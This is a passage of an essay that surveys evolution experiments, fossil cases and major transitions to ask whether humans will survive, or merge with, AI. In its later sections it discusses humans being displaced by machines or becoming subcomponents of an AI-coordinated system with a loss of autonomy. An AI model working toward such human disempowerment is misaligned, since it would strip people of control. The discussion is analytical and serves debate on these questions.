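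Parasites soon appeared: RNAs that had lost the replicase gene and could multiply only where a complete RNA, the host, supplied the enzyme. The parasites that dominated the second half of the experiment were about 500 units long, against roughly 2,000 for the hosts. In Spiegelman's tube, such a short RNA would have displaced the longer ones. Here, a parasite that eliminated every host could no longer multiply.

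By the end there were three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Until about round 190, the share of each host lineage swung, sometimes falling from nearly all the hosts to too few to detect. After that, each stayed above 3%. Mizuuchi and colleagues ran two more experiments from a sample taken about a third of the way through, and both also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, although with different mutations.

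A host that relies entirely on its own enzyme follows the p = 2 law, so rare new hosts should have failed. The droplets help explain why some survived, because a host that is rare overall can be in the majority inside one droplet. Some hosts also began using enzymes that others made. By round 228, one host's replicase could copy all five lineages.

The parasites also protected their hosts from one another. When Mizuuchi and colleagues ran a simulation without the parasite that depended on a single host lineage, that host drove out another. When they instead removed the parasite that could use all three lineages, the second host drove out the first. Each parasite held back a host that would otherwise have taken over.

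Their evidence for this is partly theoretical. When they tried to remove RNAs from the real mixture, only one removal worked, and the other missing RNAs soon reappeared. When they restarted the system with one RNA from each of the five lineages, one host died out and the other four RNAs persisted for at least 22 rounds. A follow-up study, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, supports the role of parasites. In its simulations, networks with a parasite lasted under a wider range of conditions than networks of hosts alone.

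### Lenski's bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski has followed evolution in living cells for far longer. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, he describes founding twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in 1988, six from each of two strains that differ only in a harmless marker. Every day, workers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiply for about 6.7 generations until the glucose runs out. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so every new trait comes from a mutation within its own lineage.

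Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced samples from all twelve populations every 500 generations. In most populations, they found separate lineages that coexisted for long periods while each continued to evolve, even though they lived in well-mixed flasks with one sugar, which seems like an ideal setting for exclusion. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, which reanalyses these data, reports that lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in some populations. New mutations spread so quickly within each lineage that slow displacement of one lineage by another is unlikely to explain such long coexistence.

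A faster-growing strain of bacteria can create a niche for a slower one. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* describes a case that researchers found by accident, when they noticed that some bacteria in one population formed large colonies and others formed small ones. The two strains persisted together for thousands of generations. The large-colony strain grows faster on glucose, but it releases by-products on which the small-colony strain does better. When the small-colony strain is rare, it has plenty of these by-products to itself.

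Coexistence of this kind can take a long time to evolve. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports an experiment with several kinds of microbe in well-mixed flasks, where no coexisting lineages formed in up to about 3,000 generations. In Lenski's populations, new coexisting lineages took about 16,000 generations on average to form, or more than six years of daily transfers, and many other lineages presumably died out in that time.

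### Parasites made of code

Around 1990, the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. He started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, whose descendants mutated and competed for processor time and memory (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025). Ray gave them no task, so selection favored only fast copying. The programs became shorter, as the molecules in Spiegelman's tube had.

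Some programs became shorter by dropping their copying instructions and running a neighbour's instead. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, describe this as the first ecological interaction to evolve in software of this kind. The parasites had only about 45 instructions, but they needed hosts nearby. Ray then saw hosts evolve resistance. He also saw hyperparasites, which took processor time from any parasite that tried to run their code and used that time to copy themselves. One fast-copying ancestor had produced a small community of programs that exploited one another.

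Fortuna and colleagues also describe Avida, a later system in which programs earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. Researchers can set it up so that a parasite infects only hosts that solve at least one problem the parasite also solves. Hosts then benefit from solving different problems from their neighbours, and parasites benefit from solving the same problems as the hosts. Runs that start with one kind of host and one kind of parasite develop many kinds of both, and which parasites infect which hosts changes over time.

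Parasites can even make slow copying an advantage. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) studied short programs that copy whatever program they attach to. In earlier versions, all the programs were mixed together, and fast-copying parasites drove them to extinction. In the new experiment, each program sat on a grid and could attach only to its neighbours. The programs still died out in 12 of the 20 runs, but in the eight runs that lasted two million time steps, the number of different programs generally rose.

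In one closely examined run, the copiers evolved to rewrite their own code before copying anything else. This seemingly pointless step delayed the copying of hosts and parasites equally, which reduced the parasites' relative advantage. Suppose that copying a host takes 60 steps and copying a parasite takes 20, so the parasite copies three times as fast. If every copy takes 60 extra steps, the totals become 120 and 80, and the parasite copies only one and a half times as fast. Later copiers evolved checks that blocked any program lacking certain code. At one point, only 323 of 5,671 reactions copied a parasite. The defences then became a useless burden, selection favoured simpler copiers, and parasites returned.

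A fast copier can therefore lose to a slower one if speed helps the parasites more. But parasites are not a dependable source of diversity, since they destroyed more than half of these populations before diversity could develop.

### Programs from a random soup

The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random data, whereas Ray and Hickinbotham's group wrote their first replicators themselves. The main system, bff, contains 131,072 tapes of 64 bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in a minimal programming language, and most of the others do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins random pairs of tapes end to end, runs each joined pair as a single program, and separates them again. Since a running program can change either tape, one tape can write itself onto the other. The computer does not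 score the programs or select among them.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The timing varied widely, and in a few runs they took over almost immediately. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. When the researchers placed a hand-written replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time, probably because other programs often overwrote it first. In one run that they traced in detail, the first replicator appeared at about epoch 2,355, zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators eventually took over.

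In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika discuss bff alongside the argument that complex things arise by combining simpler ones. Some results fit that argument. In a related system that used the Forth language, a trivial one-byte replicator spread first, and programs that copied whole tapes then built on it. Variants also persisted side by side when the researchers arranged programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours.

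Someone who expects newcomers to displace incumbents can cite the same experiment. After a takeover, all 131,072 tapes remain, but copies of the replicator have replaced most of their contents. *Computational Life* compares the program paired with a replicator to food. Because the number of tapes is fixed, a replicator can multiply only by overwriting what is already on them. Programs do combine in bff, but replicators erase most of the random programs they combine with.

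Later work by some of the same researchers further weakens the case for combination. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears. On average, bff needed about 5 million tested programs to produce its first replicator. Completely random tapes needed 29 million, but random tapes with a better mix of instructions needed only 94,000. The researchers also cancelled interactions that built combinations beyond a set level of complexity, and found that replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

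The 2024 paper attributed the first replicators mainly to programs modifying themselves and one another. The newer results suggest that random search can find replicators at least as easily, and that interaction matters more for spreading them than for finding them. Combination in bff is therefore better evidence about how a newcomer displaces incumbents than about how anything new arises. Knierim and colleagues still think living things gain a great deal by recombining genes, but they no longer consider bff a good model of that process.

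### What keeps a slower copier going

In these experiments, diversity survived selection where types did better after becoming rare, consistent with Chesson's conditions. When the small-colony bacteria were rare, each had more by-products available to it, and a rare RNA host suffered less from a parasite adapted to its rival. The full-length RNA in Spiegelman's tube had no such advantage, because a shorter strand copied faster however common it was. Even when rarity does help a type, chance can eliminate its last few copies before the advantage takes effect.

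Keeping populations apart helps slower copiers survive, but often only by delaying their displacement. In the mixed bff soup, the time a replicator needs to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of tapes, while on a square grid it grows with the square root. Quadrupling the number of tapes therefore doubles the time on the grid but adds only a few rounds in the mixed soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran random programs on a simulated Z80, a real computer chip. Several replicators that copied themselves a little at a time usually formed a stable community. Then replicators that could copy whole blocks of memory appeared and took over the grid. The earlier replicators had coexisted only because none of them copied well enough to displace the others.

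Selection can also preserve diversity without preserving the original incumbent. All five RNA lineages in the final network descended from the founding RNA, but the founding version had disappeared. The coexisting bacteria in Lenski's flasks are likewise mutants that replaced the strains he began with.

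## Did older forms of life survive the arrival of new ones?

The longest of the experiments with RNA, bacteria and programs has run for less than forty years. Agüera y Arcas's claim that older forms still exist covers about four billion years, so it must also fit the fossil record and the species alive today.

### The accumulation argument

Agüera y Arcas makes his case most fully in the book *What Is Intelligence?*, which starts from a view about where complexity comes from. When one species of finch splits into several with different beaks, none of the new species is usually more complex than the old one. When two organisms join permanently and reproduce as one, the result has more parts than either had alone. The book's first chapter, Antikythera's *Origins* in the online edition, presents such mergers as the half of evolution that classical theory misses. The argument has five steps:

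1. Complex things arise when simpler things combine.
2. The simpler things must therefore have existed first.
3. A combination can do things that its parts could not, so it often makes its living in a new way instead of taking over theirs.
4. It also creates new places for simpler things to live, as animals did when they evolved guts.
5. The simpler things therefore usually persist, and some of them increase.

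Tools seem to follow the same pattern, since people went on making stone knives and hand axes after the first spears.

A later chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, applies the argument to the major transitions, after which units that once reproduced alone reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight of these in 1995. According to the chapter, organisms from both sides of the change still exist for five of the eight. Bacteria live alongside eukaryotes, asexual species alongside sexual ones, and solitary insects alongside ants and termites. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the reasoning to machines in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, the usual picture of one giant mind absorbing all intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

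Steps 1 and 2 are about how new things arise. In a 2026 interview, Buchet and Agüera y Arcas discussed how widely biologists accept these steps, and Agüera y Arcas said that only a minority regard mergers as the main engine of evolution. Bacteria have survived whether or not the majority is right about this. The survival of older forms of life depends on whether steps 3 to 5 hold.

Older forms of life were lost in the die-offs and collapses that Agüera y Arcas concedes. In the book he adds that a climate collapse could end many species, perhaps including humans. He also blames the present warming on human industry, and humans are newcomers compared with most species. If a newcomer can cause a collapse, it is hard to count that collapse as an exception to what newcomers do.

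### Arthur's version for technology

The economist W. Brian Arthur made a similar argument in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, and each invention can then become a part of later ones. Doubling the number of parts from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas cited Arthur in their conversation to explain why big changes come more and more often.

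But in Arthur's theory, a new technology can also replace an old one, and then whatever served the old one loses its purpose too. When cars replaced horses, most towns no longer needed a blacksmith to make horseshoes or a workshop to build carriages. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006), where a program combined simple logic circuits into more complicated ones. Better circuits replaced earlier ones, and sometimes a single replacement made a series of other circuits obsolete. So Arthur agrees with Agüera y Arcas about how new things arise, but his theory gives much less support to the idea that the old ones persist.

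A technology is also easier to bring back than a species. Someone who finds an old horseshoe can work out how to make another, even if nobody has made one for a century, but nobody has yet managed to recreate the extinct moa from its remains.

### The Great Oxidation

For roughly the first half of the Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen and nearly all organisms were anaerobes, which live without it. Cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, split water to get hydrogen and released oxygen as waste. Between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere. Geologists date this from sulphur in ancient rocks. One mixture of sulphur isotopes forms only when the air has less than about 0.001% of today's oxygen, and it disappears from the rocks around that time.

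Oxygen harms anaerobes because it produces reactive substances, such as hydrogen peroxide, that damage enzymes containing iron. An anaerobe without defences could not live where oxygen reached it, however good it was at getting food. In *Microcosmos* (1986), Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan called this an "oxygen holocaust".

Researchers today are more cautious, since microbes of that age left too few recognisable fossils for anyone to count the species that died out. Oxygen also probably stayed well below its present level for more than a billion years, and much of the deep ocean still had none. Many lineages also adapted. Davín and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, infer that most of the major groups of bacteria began as anaerobes and that members of these groups evolved to use oxygen after the event.

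Anaerobes that did not adapt to oxygen could no longer live at the surface, but they survived in mud. In many coastal sediments, oxygen reaches only a few millimetres down because microbes near the top use it up. Organisms that depend on oxygen therefore help keep it out of the deeper mud where anaerobes live. Much later, animal guts became another refuge. The human gut now holds tens of trillions of bacteria, most of them anaerobes.

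This case fits the accumulation argument well. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, against about 2 billion for all animals and 0.06 billion for humans. Most of these bacteria live deep underground, where the estimates are very uncertain, but even a much lower figure would leave bacteria far ahead of animals. Still, the anaerobes' refuge worked partly because they are tiny. A layer of mud one centimetre thick can hold an entire community of microbes but would be of little use to anything the size of a person.

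### Brachiopods and bivalves

Brachiopods are two-shelled sea animals that look like clams but belong to a different branch of the animal kingdom. Both groups filter food from the water and have existed for around 500 million years. For the first half of that time, brachiopods were by far the more common on many seabeds. Today there are only about 400 species of brachiopod, compared with many thousands of species of bivalve, the group that includes clams, mussels and oysters. Palaeontologists long explained this by saying that bivalves were better competitors and gradually pushed the brachiopods out.

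*Clams and brachiopods—ships that pass in the night* (Stephen Jay Gould and C. Bradford Calloway, 1980) tested whether bivalves, such as clams, gradually displaced brachiopods by comparing how many genera (groups of closely related species) of each were alive at different times. If they had, the brachiopod count should have fallen as the bivalve count rose. But the two counts tended to rise and fall together, both before and after the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. The extinction itself changed their relative numbers, because it killed most of the brachiopods and affected the bivalves much less.

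Later researchers have used better data and still disagree. Payne, Heim and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic dominance of bivalves predates brachiopod diversity decline by more than 150 million years*, used the body sizes of 6,066 genera to estimate how much energy each group consumed. Bivalves were already using more energy than brachiopods long before the extinction. Their consumption later grew more than a hundredfold, far more than they could have gained by taking all the brachiopods' food. The bivalves must therefore have found new food, as step 3 of the accumulation argument predicts.

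In *Ecological interactions on macroevolutionary time scales*, Liow, Reitan and Harnik (2015) found evidence that bivalves held brachiopods back. When bivalve genera died out faster, new brachiopod genera appeared faster, as if room had opened up for them. But Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) concluded the opposite in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods following the Permian-Triassic mass extinction*. They attribute the brachiopods' decline to the extinction and the very warm seas that followed, which suited bivalves better.

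Both sides can accept that the extinction did the greatest damage, but they dispute whether bivalves then made it harder for brachiopods to recover. The Lotka-Volterra equations allow for this, since an incumbent's protection may depend on its numbers. An incumbent can therefore coexist with a newcomer for 200 million years and still lose its position quite suddenly.

Brachiopods survive today mostly in cold or deep water, fjords and dark undersea caves. They need little food, which helps them live where food is scarce.

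### Plants and birds on islands

People have carried species to islands around the world, and Dov Sax and Steven Gaines compared the results in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008). On oceanic islands, they found almost exactly one naturalised plant species (a foreign species that now reproduces in the wild) for every native one, and very few natives had died out. New Zealand has about 2,000 of each and has lost only about three native plant species, so the number of plant species growing there has roughly doubled.

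Birds have done much worse. New Zealand has lost more than 50 native bird species since people arrived, many of them to hunters, rats, cats and stoats. The brown tree snake reached Guam just after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and within about forty years it had eliminated ten of the island's twelve native forest bird species. Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, link introduced mammals such as cats and rats to the extinction of 87 bird species, 45 mammal species and 10 reptile species worldwide.

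Competition and predation affect a rare native species differently. A native plant that has become scarce may still survive on a patch of poor soil where the newcomers grow badly. Scarcity can also protect prey, but only if the predators depend on them and starve as they run out. The snakes on Guam also ate lizards, which remained plentiful, so the snakes stayed numerous while the birds disappeared.

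Suppose a population of 10,000 birds would grow by 20% a year without snakes, but snakes eat 30% of the birds every year. The population shrinks to 84% of its size each year (1.2 × 0.7), so about two birds are left after fifty years. If the snakes had depended on birds for food, they would have gone hungry well before then, and some of the birds might have survived.

Extinction counts may also understate the danger to the plants. Sax and Gaines themselves ask whether islands have an extinction debt, meaning that some living species are already in a decline that will end in extinction. A tree species whose members live for 300 years can persist for centuries after its last seedling takes root. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, argue that counting only completed extinctions misses the earlier stages, such as the loss of one local population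 after another. Most of New Zealand's naturalised plants arrived within the last 200 years, so it is too early to say that its native plants have survived them. Pasture and foreign weeds have already replaced native plants across much of the lowlands.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham, Douka and colleagues, 2014) used improved radiocarbon dating to show that they had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. By then, modern humans had overlapped with them in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years, or roughly 100 to 200 generations.

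The two populations also had children together. People whose recent ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. The fragments differ from person to person, so Vernot and Akey could recover about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome by combining DNA from 665 people (*Resurrecting Surviving Neandertal Lineages from Modern Human Genomes*, 2014).

Whether Neanderthals survived depends on whether one counts their DNA or living Neanderthals. Two per cent of the DNA of more than six billion people is Neanderthal, which is equivalent to over 100 million Neanderthal genomes, although it consists of many copies of the same fragments. Probably no more than tens of thousands of Neanderthals were ever alive at once, so most of those fragments are far more numerous now than they were then. But no Neanderthals are alive today, nobody speaks a language that they spoke, and no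 child has been born to two Neanderthal parents for about 40,000 years.

Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulated climate change, interbreeding and competition for food. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were much better than Neanderthals at exploiting the available food. But *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000 people with no competitors, and found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and chance fluctuations could have ended even the larger populations within 10,000 years. Vaesen and other colleagues later surveyed specialists, most of whom favoured explanations based on small population size.

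These explanations are compatible. A competitor that takes the best hunting grounds can split a population into small groups, which inbreeding or one hard winter could then wipe out. The newcomer would not have needed to kill anyone or even to be much more capable.

### What helped incumbents survive

Competition alone seems to eliminate older species less often than predation or poisoning does. The island plants faced mainly competitors and nearly all have survived so far, while many of the birds faced predators and died out. The Neanderthals are an exception if competition caused their extinction. They sought the same game, caves and valleys as modern humans, so the two groups' needs overlapped much more than those of a fern and a daisy.

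Refuges matter at least as much. Anaerobes survived in mud that oxygen could not enter, and brachiopods survived in cold or dark places where food was scarce. A refuge works as long as the newcomer can't live there or gains little by doing so. Neanderthals had no refuge, because modern humans eventually lived everywhere Neanderthals had, as well as in many other places. Some archaeologists have argued that a last group survived for thousands of years in southern Spain, but newer dating has cast doubt on several of the sites.

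A change is fast or slow only relative to how quickly the incumbent reproduces. A microbe that divides once a day goes through 365 million generations in a million years, which gives it a good chance of evolving a defence against oxygen. The birds of Guam had perhaps ten or twenty generations to evolve a defence against snakes. But more time doesn't guarantee survival or full recovery. The Neanderthals had at least 100 generations and still died out, and the brachiopods have recovered only partially in 250 million years.

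Four cases are too few to establish how much each factor matters, especially because the factors tend to occur together. The birds of Guam, for instance, lived on a small island and faced a predator with almost no warning.

### What the survivors leave out

The accumulation argument relies on organisms alive today, which creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. It leaves out the old forms that didn't survive the arrival of newcomers, and most of the microscopic forms among them left no fossils.

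*Evolutionary Transition* says that five of the eight transitions on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list are well supported because organisms from before and after them still exist. The other three, which happened near the origin of life, are more speculative. They include the change from RNA that served as both gene and enzyme to the present system of DNA and proteins. No organisms based on RNA alone are known to survive, if any ever existed. So we know least about the transitions that have no known survivors from before them, and in at least some of these the new forms may have completely displaced the old ones.

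Many of today's asexual animals and plants, such as certain lizards and dandelions, descend from sexual ancestors, so although they show that a species can live without sex, they did not survive from a time before it. Chimpanzees and gorillas survived the eighth transition, from primate societies to human ones, but no other kind of human did. At least four other kinds, including our closest relatives, lived alongside our own within the last 100,000 years.

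A kind of life can also persist while nearly all its lineages die out. In *Bacterial diversification through geological time*, Louca, Shih and colleagues (2018) estimated that 1.4 to 1.9 million bacterial lineages are alive today and that each has a 3% to 5% chance of extinction per million years. At 4%, a lineage has about a 1.8% chance (e⁻⁴) of lasting another 100 million years. If we start with 1.5 million lineages and ignore any new ones, about 27,000 would survive, and bacteria would still be everywhere. Louca and colleagues conclude that most bacterial lineages that ever lived are extinct.

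Large animals that breed slowly make a better comparison for humans than bacteria do. As modern humans spread across the world over roughly the last 50,000 years, Australia lost about 88% of its genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 36% and Africa 18%. Researchers still argue over how much of this climate caused. One common explanation for Africa's low figure is that its animals had evolved alongside humans for much longer, which would be another sign that slow change helps older species survive.

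Unlike other large mammals, however, humans number more than eight billion, live on every continent and can eat almost anything. This should make us much harder to eliminate than giant kangaroos were, and it's probably a better reason for confidence than the survival of bacteria. But numbers offer less protection against something that affects the whole planet at once, as oxygen did.

### A narrower claim

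Someone who favors the accumulation argument could drop the claim that incumbents generally persist and argue instead that a newcomer usually adds more than it removes when it makes its living in a new way. Bivalves expanded mostly by using food that brachiopods had never touched. Louca and colleagues estimate that bacterial diversity has kept rising for the past billion years, while animals and plants spread. Neanderthals met a newcomer very much like themselves, which may be why they had no niche left. Machines don't eat or breathe, so on this view humans should expect to coexist with them more easily than Neanderthals did with us.

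I think this narrower claim fits the evidence better, but cyanobacteria harmed anaerobes and snakes harmed birds despite being different from them. The claim therefore holds only if the newcomer's activities, including its waste, don't disrupt the conditions the incumbent needs.

Unlike any earlier incumbent, humans can also see a newcomer coming and act. They could slow the change down, or keep some land, energy and institutions for themselves. Deliberate protection can work. The Guam rail, a flightless bird, survived the snakes because people caught the last ones in the 1980s, bred them in captivity and later released their descendants on nearby islands without snakes. But the people who saved the rail had power over both the bird and the places where it could live. To be protected in the same way, humans would have to keep that power themselves or depend on the machines to use it on their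 behalf.

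## What happens to partners that merge, and could humans and AI merge?

An incumbent can also survive by becoming part of the newcomer. The bacteria that became mitochondria survived this way, and humans might too. Agüera y Arcas expects them to persist as part of something larger. Whether people should want this depends on what happens to the parts after a merger, and on whether humans and AI could merge in the same sense.

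### The major transitions

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 list is the usual starting point:

1. Loose self-copying molecules came together in compartments.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA that had served as both gene and enzyme.
4. Simple cells gave rise to eukaryotes.
5. Asexual populations gave rise to sexual ones.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
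7. Solitary animals gave rise to colonies in which most members don't breed, such as those of ants.
8. Primate societies gave rise to human societies with language.

Later biologists complained that the list lacks unity, as Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson did in the title of their 2011 chapter, *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution*. When genes joined into chromosomes, they began to be copied together instead of separately. Language changed how people pass on information, but people still reproduce as individuals. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey therefore distinguishes changes in how organisms store and transmit information from transitions in individuality, which also create a new and larger unit of selection.

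Groups are units of selection if they differ, produce new groups that resemble them, and leave more or fewer offspring because of the differences they pass on. Beehives qualify. One colony can found another, and the two are alike because their bees descend from one queen. Rainey thinks human societies don't meet these conditions, because one society can replace another, much as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but it doesn't leave offspring societies as a hive does.

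Researchers disagree about whether groups of humans have already merged into larger organisms. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that closed groups of humans, each with its own culture, became a kind of primitive organism more than half a million years ago. But *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that people can depend on one another completely without belonging to a larger thing that reproduces. For example, hardly anyone today could grow their own food, make their own medicine and build their own house, but the countries they live in don't reproduce.

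Biologists call a transition fraternal if relatives stay together, like the cells of an animal, which all descend from one egg. They call it egalitarian if unrelated partners join, a misleading name because the partners often end up very unequal.

### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

The eukaryotic cell is the best-known case of symbiogenesis, in which a lasting merger produces a new kind of organism. More than 1.5 billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The archaeon may have swallowed the bacterium, or the bacterium may have invaded it. Nobody knows what each gained at first, and the relationship may have started out hostile.

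The bacterium multiplied inside its host, so when the host divided, both daughter cells received some of the bacteria. From then on, a bacterium that killed its host destroyed its own home. A host with helpful bacteria left more descendants, and so did the bacteria inside it.

The bacteria then lost most of their genes, in two ways. Some genes became unnecessary. If the host already supplies a nutrient, a bacterium can lose the gene for making it and come to no harm. Other genes moved to the nucleus, where the cell keeps most of its DNA:

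1. A mitochondrion breaks open, and a piece of its DNA ends up in a chromosome in the nucleus.
2. The cell now has the gene in both places.
3. If the nuclear copy works and its protein can get back into the mitochondria, the mitochondrial copy is no longer necessary.
4. Mutations eventually delete the mitochondrial copy.

Almost all gene transfer is from the mitochondria to the nucleus. A cell has many mitochondria and can survive when one bursts and releases its DNA, but most cells have only one nucleus and die without it.

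Free-living relatives of the mitochondrion's ancestor usually have between one thousand and several thousand genes. Human mitochondria keep 37. Thirteen of these carry instructions for proteins, and the other 24 carry instructions for RNA that helps build those proteins. A human mitochondrion needs more than 1,000 kinds of protein, so the nucleus provides the instructions for about 99% of them, including the enzymes that copy the mitochondrion's own DNA.

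### Did the bacterium survive?

The bacterial lineage that became mitochondria certainly survived, and in numbers alone, few bacteria have been more successful. A single liver cell can contain more than a thousand mitochondria, and nearly all animals, plants and fungi have them.

Mitochondria have lost almost all their independence. The cell controls how many it has and digests the damaged ones, which is more control than a farmer has over his cattle. So the mitochondrion is both absorbed and subordinate, and its lineage has also grown enormously.

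The bacterium lost its independence, but the archaeon did not take sole control. Many bacterial genes, including some from that bacterium, now sit in the nucleus and help run the whole cell. Most yeast genes with recognisable relatives in bacteria or archaea resemble the bacterial ones more closely, although not all of these came from the mitochondrion's ancestor. Free-living relatives of that bacterium are among the most abundant organisms in the sea, so the older kind also persisted outside the merger, as the accumulation argument predicts.

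Partners can still come into conflict after they merge. Most plants pass on mitochondria only through their seeds, so making pollen doesn't help mitochondria spread. In many species, some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it more resources for seeds. Nuclear genes are passed on through both pollen and seeds, and some have evolved to restore pollen production.

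A merger also doesn't guarantee that a partner will stay forever. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them for more than a billion years. It could lose them because it gets energy in other ways, and because genes it picked up from other bacteria do the one remaining job it needed them for.

A merger with AI that benefited the human lineage could still make the individual humans in it miserable, because people, unlike mitochondria, have plans that a merger can frustrate.

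### How separate things begin to reproduce as one

It is hard to explain how any merger starts. Selection can act on groups only if they already reproduce, but reproduction is complicated and is itself most naturally explained by selection. Rainey's answer, which he calls ecological scaffolding, is that conditions outside the group can at first make it reproduce.

He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. His colleagues put an equal mixture of the two into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, used the samples to start 60 new wells, and discarded everything else.

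When the experimenters chose wells at random to seed the next round, the faster-growing green strain eliminated the red strain within 35 rounds, an ordinary case of competitive exclusion. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both strains persisted. This happened because wells that green took over left no descendants, not because the bacteria had become more cooperative.

The arrangement still depended on an experimenter. In simulations, however, the partners evolved interactions that kept their proportions steady, and offspring communities still resembled their parents after the outside selection stopped. Rainey expects real partners to evolve in the same direction.

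In 2023, he suggested that a law could act as the scaffold for humans and AI. It could require every person to own an AI device and every child to receive a new one with a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Human-device pairs would then differ, reproduce and pass on their differences, without the device having to be encoded in human DNA. The device would depend on its human from the start, and selection could make the human depend on the device.

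Rainey concedes that much of this could apply to hammers, which people also depend on and improve. He thinks AI is different because it learns from its user and responds immediately. He worries most that a government or religious group could decide what every child's device contains.

### Rainey and Hochberg's argument

In an opinion article in the journal PNAS in September 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argued more broadly that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual as they come to depend on each other. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reposts the article's opening, which imagines an AI spread across the world that works as a single system rather than copying itself. This AI advises people, carries information between them, learns from them and probably modifies its own code. Nobody would have to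 plan the whole system, because economic and other competition could favour an AI that becomes part of human affairs and lasts.

They point to three mechanisms already at work, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025):

- **Social structures.** AI systems influence who finds a partner, who gets a job and who gets an education, all of which can affect how many children people have.
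- **Feedback loops.** People train AI, AI changes how people behave, and the changed behaviour becomes material for more training.
- **Dependence.** People who leave memory, decisions and coordination to AI may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

These mechanisms make a merger more likely, but they are not enough to produce one. Someone with a pacemaker may depend on it for every heartbeat, and it may well affect how many children she has. But her children don't inherit a pacemaker, so she and the device are not a unit of selection.

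In the future that Rainey and Hochberg describe, humans supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Hochberg said that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable organisms. This is true of the organisms, but their parts don't necessarily benefit. A stable beehive, for example, contains thousands of workers that will almost never have offspring.

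The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says that humans could become subcomponents of something that AI coordinates. It reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether this change would be adaptive, and want people to steer it towards cooperation while keeping human agency. But if these transitions normally involve a loss of autonomy, people may be able to keep their agency only by stopping partway.

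### Components that come from within

The comparison with mitochondria has a weakness, because the bacterium came from outside the host cell, whereas people make AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that this doesn't rule out a merger. A transition is autogenic if a lineage itself produces a new component that then becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring.

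Most things that lineages produce never lead to a new kind of individual. Extra copies of genes stay part of the same organism. Tools and languages only change how people live and which traits help them.

Occasionally, something a lineage produces becomes a lineage of its own. A cancer that began in one dog thousands of years ago now spreads from dog to dog during mating, and its cells all descend from that first animal. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have contagious cancers too. These cancers evolve separately from their hosts, and they show that a new lineage can harm the one that produced it.

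A harmful offshoot can also become useful. In some laboratory bacteria, cells produce glue that holds them together in a floating mat. Mutants that make no glue benefit from the mat without helping to hold it together, and too many of them will sink it. But they can swim away and start new mats elsewhere. Under the right conditions, they act rather like eggs or sperm, and the mats begin to reproduce through them.

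### Three routes for AI

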